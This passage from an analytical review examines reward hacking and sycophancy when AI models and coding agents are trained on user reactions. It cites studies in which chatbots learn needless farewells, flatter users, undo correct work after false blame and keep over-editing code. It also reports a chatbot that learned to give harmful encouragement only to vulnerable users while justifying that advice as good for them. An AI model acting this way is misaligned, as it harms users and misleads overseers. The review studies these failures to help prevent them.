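R is the gold reward relative to the original model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit fades. Each method has its own α and β. Gao and colleagues note that the second formula probably fails very close to d = 0.

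In the best-of-*n* formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and then reward answers far longer than anyone wants.

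They also calculated what would happen if developers trained a new proxy on fresh judgments *k* times along the way. Under simplifying assumptions, this would add βd log *k* to the final reward. That is encouraging for companies that update their models every few hours, because fresh data can correct a reward model that mispredicts users. But it can't correct users' own mistakes in judging the work, and the experiment did not measure those mistakes because it treated the stand-in judge as always right.

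### What later work confirmed and corrected

The rise and fall is common but not universal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found it often, across a wide range of environments and reward functions. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that where the peak falls must depend on how many comparisons were used to train the proxy, so no single distance is safe for every reward model.

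*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) says that as best-of-*n* and similar methods optimize more strongly, true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper presents a theorem that true reward can change direction at most once. That seems too general, since in the example with rare fakes, true value rises, falls and rises again. But where there is a single peak, the paper's practical advice holds, which is to find the peak using a sample of outputs with known true rewards and stop optimizing there.

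Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. If the errors were also independent of value, their theorem would rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues had measured. They favor the explanation that the errors aren't independent, and that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make the answer worse. The same is true in the example of the agent with 12 steps.

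The discussion so far concerns single answers, but *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models that move around small text-based grids. In these grids, the observed reward differs from a hidden reward that represents what the designers want. Training models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward widened the gap between the two. The models were already competent enough to find a strategy that scored well on the observed reward, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one.

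These grids are far simpler than a codebase. The models also failed partly because the prompts did not tell them the goal. In a race around a track, telling one large untrained model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, out of a maximum of about 45.

### A definition of reward hacking

Reward hacking requires a measure that looked reasonable before it was optimized, as well as a fall in the true reward. If a company trained an agent to annoy users, the users would be worse off, but the agent wouldn't have exploited a flaw in the measure.

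*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which for a company could be the agent it currently offers. A reward is a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for this proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

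One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow. The true goal is to minimize total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with less commuting time. But when they optimized average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward became about 25 times worse.

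Under this definition, a company whose agent improves by only half as much as its dashboard shows has not suffered reward hacking, because the agent is still better than before. By the same definition, a correlation in existing logs establishes little, because it describes only what the current agent does. If that agent never submits 3,000-line edits, the logs contain no information about whether users would judge them well.

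### Why a distance penalty helps only in part

Ordinary drivers almost never block on-ramps the way these cars do. This suggests penalizing a new policy for departing from the base policy. Developers who train chatbots on human preferences commonly do this by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence between the two policies from the reward.

Such penalties help. In the five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, training without a penalty was disastrous, while the best KL penalty kept the true reward close to the base policy's or above it. But the best penalty was the one that gave the highest true reward, which a company usually can't see.

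Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but didn't improve the true reward at any given distance, although they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

KL divergence also increases very little when rare but extreme behaviour becomes somewhat more common. Suppose the original agent produces a certain kind of fake once in a million sessions, with a reward of 10,000 each time. Raising the frequency to one in a thousand adds about 10 to the average reward but only about 0.006 to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true value. Capping the reward prevents this. Cursor's simplified example already has a cap because it gives a fixed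 reward for each accepted suggestion, but a reward based on the number of retained characters has no cap.

Agents pose a further problem because small changes in their behavior accumulate over many steps. Suppose training raises the chance that an agent deletes something important from 0.1% to 1% per step. The old and new versions look nearly identical at any single step, but over 200 steps the chance of at least one deletion rises from 18% to 87%. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how often two versions of an agent reach each situation, rather than their choices at each step. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

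They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, which penalizes behaviour that was rare under the base policy much more heavily. This gives them a guarantee:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. With the correlation of 0.71 from the simplest case and a χ² divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.27, but a proxy gain of 0.7 does not guarantee any true gain.

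In a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, training with the usual KL penalty did not improve on the base policy. The new penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement from training directly on the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* argues that this method optimizes one fixed proxy and lacks strong guarantees for other proxies that have the same correlation with the true reward. It proposes training against the worst of those proxies instead.

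A penalty on distance from the base policy can't separate good new behavior from bad. An agent that discovers a better way to debug moves away from that policy, just as one that discovers a new way to cheat does. If the current agent already oversells its work in a tenth of sessions, it can do so more often without moving very far.

### When is it safe to optimize a proxy?

A signal can be very accurate in ordinary use and still fail under optimization. In the example with rare fakes, the correlation between signal and value is 0.85, compared with 0.71 when appeal varies evenly. The more accurate signal gives better results with 100 candidates but much worse results with 1,000. A company that checked 100 random outputs would have a 90% chance of finding no fakes.

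What matters is how large the errors are in the cases that optimization favours. Optimizing a proxy is safe under any of these conditions:

- The proxy is the true reward on a different scale. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier work found that only such a proxy is unhackable in the strict sense.
- The error is small everywhere. If the signal is never off by more than some amount, the option with the highest signal is at most twice that amount worse than the best one. Laidlaw and colleagues found that realistic proxies can be off by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.
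- The error is independent of value and has a light tail, and the company only selects among existing candidates. Training can break this condition by giving the agent new ways to raise the error.
- The new agent stays close enough to the old one, across whole sessions, for the χ² guarantee to be positive.
- The company measures true value separately and stops when it no longer improves.

Even a poor proxy can be useful if optimization stops in time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a version of this called "Goldilocks' Law", in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a flawed proxy can cause a catastrophe, but a sufficiently constrained one can still improve on the status quo.

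User signals are unlikely to meet the first three conditions. Users miss some serious faults, and an agent can often shift effort from real work to making a better impression. The last two conditions are more realistic, but both require some knowledge of true value. A company can't estimate r from acceptances alone, or find the peak of a curve it doesn't measure. It needs another source of evidence, such as expert reviews of randomly chosen sessions, and it has to avoid optimizing the agent against that evidence too.

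## Do agents learn to please the people who judge them?

Language models often flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates two forms of it. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that accepts the answer shows sycophantic agreement. A model that calls the user fantastic shows sycophantic praise, even if it then corrects the arithmetic. In an agent, agreement usually does more harm than praise, because the agent may go on to act on the user's mistake.

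Training on users' reactions could encourage agents to flatter users and agree with them, since people tend to like both. The best measurements come from studies of chatbots and explicit reactions, such as hearts and thumbs up or down. Studies of coding agents are newer and measure the behaviour without tracing its cause.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can hold a finger on a response and choose a heart. The paper calls this an implicit signal, although a heart is an explicit reaction.

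Meta wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, but the chatbot has enough traffic for that to be enough. To test the link with satisfaction, Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day reactions with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of responses with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of still being active were 8% higher. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

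This is weaker support than it sounds. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of giving hearts. People who already like the chatbot also tend both to give hearts and to come back, and the analysis controlled for first-day use, which only partly addresses this.

Meta then trained a reward model on a million messages, 10% of which had received a heart, to predict whether a message would get one. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier models had a 0.95 correlation with their live heart rates. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to help only with tone and style. It also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals.

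Finally, Meta trained three versions of a larger model. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses, and training reinforced the one with the best score. Only the weight on hearts in that score differed between versions. The reward models for helpfulness and safety, both based on expert annotators' judgments, always had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A KL penalty limited how far each version could move from the original. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

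| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions | – | roughly halved | roughly halved |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive version. The 95% confidence intervals for these gains are 0.7% to 19% and 19% to 37%. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, but the same person usually sends several, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

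Han and colleagues give the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers, using a formula in which only the gap between two scores matters:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The aggressive version's average gap from the baseline is 0.25, which by this formula means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The moderate version's gap is 0.07, so they would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time. The loss is real, but most users would struggle to notice it in any single answer.

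They would be more likely to notice the tone. The optimized versions wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, but their responses were almost the same length. The heart rate rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

### Where the farewells came from

The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them a fantastic day and said "Bye!" again and again. In another example from Han and colleagues, an optimized response to a simple greeting told the user it had been nice chatting.

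They traced this to the training data. Users tend to give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model therefore learned to score farewells highly, and the chatbot learned to produce them. This is an example of causal Goodhart. Users who have got what they wanted are more likely both to leave and to give a heart, but saying goodbye sooner doesn't help them get what they wanted.

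The drop in follow-up questions fits the same explanation. A message that ends with "How can I help you further?" invites a reply, so it is less likely to be the last message and receive the heart that users give when they leave.

But the farewells can account for only a small part of the extra hearts. The aggressive version said "bye" in about 2.1% more of its messages than the baseline did. If those messages received hearts at twice the average rate, they would raise the total by about 2%, and the actual rise was 28%. The warmer tone probably explains much more of the increase. That makes the experiment harder to judge, because a warmer tone, unlike an unwanted goodbye, may be something users value. Han and colleagues say their methods, a sentiment classifier and reading examples by hand, could not reliably detect subtler changes in behaviour.

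### Did the moderate weight avoid the problem?

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. They conclude that testing different weights effectively limits it in practice, although they consider the problem unsolved. The moderate version's results give this conclusion some support. Its gain in hearts was about a third of the aggressive version's, its loss in helpfulness was a little over a quarter, and it did not get stuck repeating goodbyes.

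But the other rows of the table look worse for the lower-weight version. Its rate of "bye" nearly tripled, an increase about 60% as large as the aggressive version's. It lost as many follow-up questions as the aggressive version, and its safety violations rose at least as much. The lower weight seems to have made the habit too mild to notice when reading individual conversations, though word counts still revealed it.

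Some of these changes may be harmless. Only 2% of messages contain a farewell, and some users probably welcome fewer routine questions. But Meta published no result showing that people who used the moderate version came back more often, which was its reason for choosing hearts. Such a result would make the case for moderate weights stronger.

Meta also needed separate helpfulness and safety scores to see what got worse when it rewarded hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the scores together. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several user behaviours over different periods. Developers can then see which behaviour a model is exploiting and change whether training encourages or discourages it.

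### Longer conversations as the goal

Some companies have optimized directly for engagement, meaning how much people use a product. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters.

In the simplest version of the company's method, a chatbot's message counts as engaging if the user replies to it. The company trained a reward model on this label. Without changing the chatbot, it then generated several candidate replies and showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. In the company's A/B tests, the average conversation became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%.

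Chai and Meta both treated their signal as a sign that people liked the chatbot, but Chai's would train a chatbot to keep talking and Meta's would train it to stop. A farewell that ends the conversation gets the lowest possible score under Chai's scheme, but is unusually likely to earn a heart under Meta's.

Longer conversations are close to the purpose of an entertainment app, but they make less sense as a goal for a coding agent. A developer may send 30 messages because the agent keeps failing to fix her bug.

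### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and the decision to launch.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment is that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

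For example, suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 3 points higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward and the memory change each shift the scores 2 points towards flattery. With either change alone, the frank answer still wins by 1 point. With both, the flattering answer wins by 1, a problem that testing each change separately would have missed.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

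OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add that return visits influenced which version of the update OpenAI chose. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was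 too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going.

User signals therefore favoured sycophancy twice, first as a training reward and then as a reason to choose HH. Removing the thumbs reward would have dealt only with the first.

It is unclear how much the thumbs reward contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked, which is more definite than the company's published account. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI went back to. The thumbs reward was introduced in April, so it can't explain that version's sycophancy.

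### Would a longer-term signal have helped?

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A few days later, it also promised to change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model before release. It would also treat problems such as deception or unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results looked good.

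The changes to the release process address the failure more directly. Return visits already reflect a longer period of use than a thumbs-up on a single answer, and HH did better on that measure too. Some users might have tired of the flattery after months, but OpenAI would have had to wait that long to find out, and others might never have tired of it.

A study in *Science*, reported in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged that someone was in the wrong, the models still sided with that person in 51% of cases. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic conversation made people up to 28% less willing to apologize or resolve a conflict, yet participants preferred the sycophantic models. Ratings and return visits would not reveal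 this kind of harm, because the people harmed like the product.

Return visits remained a goal at OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says people return because ChatGPT is useful. No doubt many do, but the return rate alone doesn't distinguish them from people who return for flattery.

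Even so, a company can reduce sycophancy while pursuing growth. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The claim has some support from an outside research lab, Transluce, which found that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence.

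### When someone wrongly blames the agent

These tests cover conversations, mostly personal ones. Myra Cheng, who led the *Science* study, says in KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) that chatbots also gush over people's code, but her study did not measure that. Worse, an agent that does real tasks can undo correct work because someone complained about it.

In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks to test this. In each, the agent starts with correct work and is then falsely told that it caused a problem. The files contain evidence in favour of the work, but the facts that would settle the matter are in a system the agent can't reach. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for the missing facts. Mao and colleagues measured any damage the agent caused by replaying later events, such as visits to a website, and counting how many now failed.

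In one task, a manager blames a website's approved security certificate setting for an error. There is no replacement certificate, so removing the setting would cut off secure access to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this but removed it anyway, while three other models kept the setting and asked for the certificate provider to check.

Across all the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol damaged correct work in 48% of runs. The 14 models tested in Claude Code ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60% for MiniMax-M2.7, with Claude Opus 5 at 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate stayed between 48% and 50% in three other agent programs, so Claude Code doesn't explain the damage. The result is consistent with Transluce's finding, since a model can be better at questioning a delusion and still give in too easily to a manager.

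The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the damaging change. The stronger models did this less often, but when they did, they had often already found the evidence that supported the work. An accusation from someone in authority did the most harm of the kinds of pressure tested. Agents also used the evidence less when they had just finished the work themselves.

### When the user keeps asking for more

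In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested a milder kind of pressure. They gave 60 small programs, already in good shape, to Codex and Claude Code, which ran five models between them. A simulated user then asked ten times for further refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) but never specified what to change. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn, yet the agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

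On the 50 smallest programs, the models changed between 8 and 31 times the original number of lines before they first stopped editing. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, after about three turns on average. But it started again when the user kept asking, and its later edits totaled almost seven times the original code.

Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited code in turns where they said no change was needed. Opus 4.8 did this in 72% of such turns on the larger programs. A keyword search found about 600 turns with such a statement, and the agent edited code in about 170 of them. The paper counts those same turns as false alarms when it rates the accuracy of the search, so the 72% figure deserves some caution. Some of the turns may be real contradictions, and others may be ordinary remarks that matched the keywords.

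The simulated user was deliberately demanding, and an agent that keeps editing after ten requests for more refactoring may be following instructions too literally instead of seeking approval. The practical result is similar, because someone still has to review the unnecessary changes.

### Does training on user reactions cause this?

Neither study shows that training on user reactions causes agents to defer to managers and repeated requests. Agents could also learn to do this when companies train them to follow instructions, and neither study varied how the models were trained. A clear answer would require training the same agent with and without user reactions and then giving both versions these tests.

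Some ways of scoring user behaviour would encourage agents to please the people who judge them. In the Qwen Team's training data, for example, a repeated request counts as disapproval of the previous response. If an agent correctly says that the code needs no more refactoring and the user asks again, that correct answer gets a negative label.

The incentive is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a reviewer objects to correct code, and the agent's reward is +1 if she accepts its response and −1 if she rejects it. If the agent makes the change she wants, it gets +1. If it defends the code and persuades her with probability *q*, its average reward is

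*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

This is below 1 unless the agent is certain to persuade her, so giving in always pays at least as well. It stops paying only if the damage later counts against the agent. Let *d* be the chance that someone traces the damage back to this session, and *L* the size of the resulting penalty. Defending the code then earns more if

*dL* > 2(1 − *q*)

If the agent would persuade the reviewer 70% of the time, and one in ten cases of damage gets traced back, the penalty would have to be more than six times the usual reward. A company that collects its feedback within an hour of an edit will miss most damage that appears later, so its *d* will be very small.

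Agents may also be less sycophantic in coding than in chat. Developers can run the code, so some bad changes show up at once, and a company can reward passing tests as well as pleasing users. Meta's largest gains came from emotional conversations, where there is no equivalent of a failing test. But tests don't protect against sycophancy when a reviewer objects to something the tests don't cover, as in the tasks Mao and colleagues designed.

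Companies can also limit the damage without retraining the model. Mao and colleagues tested a written rule requiring the agent to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. Across two models and four agent programs, this reduced the share of runs with damage from 42% to 13%. Another method monitored the agent for signs that it was accepting blame or ignoring evidence, then blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or the user reconfirmed the request. That reduced the share to 11%. But every accusation in these tests was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have done no damage. The results therefore don't show whether these safeguards also make agents slower to fix real mistakes.

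## Whose reactions steer the training?

If agents learn to please the people who judge them, it matters who those people are. Some users react far more often than others, some never react, and some work for employers that don't let AI companies train on their data. The reactions used in training can therefore come from a group very different from users as a whole.

### How five users can outweigh ninety-five

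Suppose a coding agent has 100 users. In a week, 95 of them give one signal each, such as accepting or rejecting an edit, and the other five give twenty each. Those five supply 100 of the 195 signals, or 51%. In general, if a fraction *f* of users each give *m* times as many signals as everyone else, their share of the data is

*fm* / (*fm* + 1 − *f*)

Suppose the company compares two versions of the agent. The 95 light users accept 60% of version A's edits and 50% of version B's, while the five heavy users accept 50% of A's and 60% of B's. Pooling all the signals gives 54.9% for A and 55.1% for B, so B scores higher even though A suits 95 of the 100 users better. Training directly on the signals also tends to favor the heavy users' preferences, because the algorithm optimizes an average in which each signal counts equally.

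This isn't always a mistake. People who use the agent twenty times as much receive twenty times as many edits, and a company that wants to maximize the number of good edits should give each edit, rather than each person, equal weight. But that argument fails if the five react more often without using the agent more. It is also weak if the light users use the agent less because it works badly for them.

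The pooled figure is also less precise than it looks. If each heavy user's twenty signals all reflect the same personal taste, the average is about as noisy as one taken over 18 equally active users.

### Some tasks attract more reactions

Only about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot receive a heart, and Han and colleagues found that these hearts cluster in "AI bonding", recommendations and personal writing. They don't publish the proportions, but if AI bonding made up 5% of messages and received hearts at ten times the rate of everything else, it would account for about a third of all hearts.

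Meta deliberately over-represented messages with hearts in the reward model's training data. This increased the proportion of messages with hearts, but did not change who had given the hearts or what they had been talking about.

The labels also don't distinguish users who disliked a message from users who never give hearts to anything. Every message without a heart gets the label 0, so excellent tax advice is labeled 0 if the user moves on without reacting.

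Meta's training only compared responses to the same prompt, so it didn't simply favour companionship over tax advice. But a reward model that has learned to associate hearts with affectionate wording may also score that wording higher in an answer about tax.

Coding agents have a similar gap. When a developer asks an agent to explain a function or compare two designs, the agent may write no code whose survival a company could measure. In those cases, training on code survival provides no feedback on how well the agent did the task.

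### Whose data companies may use

Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that the company doesn't train on data from customers who turn on Privacy Mode. If Privacy Mode is off, Cursor may use prompts, code and editor actions to train its models. Under this rule, Composer's live training can use data only from people who have Privacy Mode off.

Those people are unlikely to be a random sample. Cursor's help page *Privacy and data* says in one place that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and in another that it is on by default for Enterprise teams. Either way, an administrator can prevent members from turning it off. *Cursor*, a guidance page from Britain's environment department (Defra), adds that users of the Free and Pro plans choose for themselves, and tells government staff to keep the setting on while they work.

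Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has similarly trained on interaction data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opt out, but not from Business and Enterprise users. The data can include which outputs a user accepted or modified, how they moved around the project, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

JetBrains, which makes programming editors, turns off the sharing of detailed code data by default, except on a free non-commercial licence for individuals. Employees using a company licence can share this data only if an administrator allows it. According to Zed's *Privacy for Business*, business users of its editor can't even send ratings of the AI's answers unless an administrator enables this. Anthropic lets Claude Code users on consumer plans switch off training on their future sessions, and covers its commercial products separately.

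These rules have good reason to protect confidential code, but they also give individual users much more influence on training than employees of large companies. Individuals probably work on more small, new projects and fewer old codebases with strict review rules, so an agent trained on their reactions may learn to make quick, sweeping edits that a large company's reviewers would reject. The size of this effect depends on how many people opt out and how differently they work, and the policies don't include figures for either.

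Data from Microsoft employees may partly fill the gap. GitHub started training on their interaction data before the policy change, and it reports that acceptance rates rose in multiple languages. These developers work in a large company, so their reactions may resemble those of GitHub's business customers more closely than a hobbyist's would. But they also work for the company that owns Copilot and share its tools and coding conventions.

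### What the user was doing at the time

Even the same person may accept a suggestion at one moment and reject it at another. Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft studied this in *Reading Between the Lines: Modeling User Behavior and Costs in AI-Assisted Programming* (not to be confused with Google's similarly titled study). They watched 21 programmers use the August 2022 version of Copilot on short tasks. Right after the session, each programmer reviewed a recording of it and labelled what they had been doing between logged events, using 12 categories such as writing new code, checking a suggestion or waiting for one.

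The programmers accepted 34% of suggestions overall. They accepted 98% when they were "deferring thought", meaning they planned to check the suggestion later, and 12% when they were thinking about new code to write.

The 98% figure is high partly because the definition of deferring thought includes accepting the suggestion. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Some had accepted a suggestion just to see it with code highlighting, or to find out what Copilot would propose on the next line. A reward based on acceptance gives the same credit whether or not the programmer checked the suggestion first.

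The timing of a suggestion also seems to affect its chances of being accepted a good deal, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on the definition above. Programmers accepted 58% of the suggestions that appeared after they had been waiting for one, compared with 22% of those that appeared after they had been writing a prompt for Copilot. Part of this gap may be due to differences in the suggestions, since someone who waits for help has often reached a point where the next line is predictable.

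Mozannar and colleagues propose detecting what the programmer is doing and adjusting to it, for example by holding back suggestions while she writes a prompt. That would probably help her, but a model trained only on acceptance could use the same clues to show more suggestions whenever she is likely to accept them without reading them.

Acceptance rates also varied widely between individuals, from 14% to 61%. The ten programmers with more professional experience accepted 30% on average, and the other eleven accepted 38%. People who had used Copilot before accepted 38%, compared with 29% for first-time users. Mozannar and colleagues say they had too few participants to draw conclusions from these gaps, and the spread within each group was about twice as large as the gap between groups. The tasks also differed between participants, lasted at most about 20 minutes, and were almost all in Python.

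### Predicting acceptance without reading the code

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, also found that acceptance depends heavily on the person. The researchers analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company, looking for features that differed clearly between accepted and rejected suggestions.

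Such features included a developer's recent acceptance rate and the acceptance rate of the whole project, but not the length of the suggestion or its similarity to the preceding code.

They then trained a small neural network to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion before she saw it. Its 12 inputs were averages and counts from the past week for the developer and the project, plus the editor version. None described the suggestion. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network was right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

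The editor version mattered most. According to the company, newer editors usually came with newer models, and Jiang, Li and colleagues suspect the models did not reflect changes in the programming libraries. The developer's past acceptance rate came second, and leaving it out reduced accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on the balanced test set and 6.5 points on one with the natural proportions.

Quality may still be important. Jiang, Li and colleagues point out that the most important factor, whether the code matches what the developer intends, can't be observed when the suggestion appears. A developer's high past acceptance rate could also mean that the tool works well for her kind of code, not that she is easy to please. Still, acceptance depends a lot on who the developer is, and a company that ignores this may credit the model for acceptances that came from having easy-to-please users.

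Using such a predictor to hide unwelcome suggestions, as the paper proposes, could make the skew worse. Suppose two developers each see 100 suggestions, and the first accepts 40 while the second accepts 10. Each supplies half the data. Now suppose a filter removes 98.5% of the suggestions they would reject and 14% of those they would accept, roughly in line with the paper's error rates. The first developer would see about 35 suggestions and the second about 10. The second would then supply only 22% of the data, and the next model would learn mostly from the first.

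### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

In these examples, a group's influence depends on how much of the data it supplies. But a small group can change how a model behaves towards that group alone, even if everyone else reacts the opposite way.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, whose reactions came from another language model. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the especially good and especially bad reactions and used the updated version in the next round.

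In one of the four settings, which resembled therapy, a user might say he was tempted to take drugs again. At first, all the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for supporting such wishes, and within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft.

Since most real users wouldn't reward this, Williams and colleagues then divided the users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whose background information suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. The others came across as independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In two cases that differed only in the description of the user's character, the chatbot gave different advice.

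A simple calculation explains why the majority offered so little protection. Suppose harmful encouragement earns +1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else, while good advice earns 0 from both. If a fraction *f* of users is vulnerable and the chatbot encourages everyone, its average reward is

*f* − (1 − *f*) = 2*f* − 1

Encouraging every user gives the chatbot a positive average reward only if more than half of users are vulnerable. If it encourages only vulnerable users, its average reward is *f*, the fraction of users who are vulnerable, which is positive however small the group is. With 2% vulnerable users, the average reward is −0.96 for encouraging everyone and +0.02 for encouraging only the vulnerable. Other users' disapproval protects vulnerable users only if the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart.

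Williams and colleagues found that the result held even when they marked the two groups by differences other than an explicit statement that someone was gullible. They also examined the reasoning that a version of the chatbot trained with 10% vulnerable users wrote before answering. In it, the chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a reviewer looking for an openly stated plan to exploit people would usually have found none.

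This is one way user reactions are riskier than paid annotators' judgments. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. With users, it has the conversation and perhaps a memory of earlier ones. A coding agent also has access to the project, including whether it has tests and perhaps whether the user ever asks for corrections. It could conceivably learn to do careless work only for people who never check, though Williams and colleagues did not test coding agents.

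### How far the result carries over

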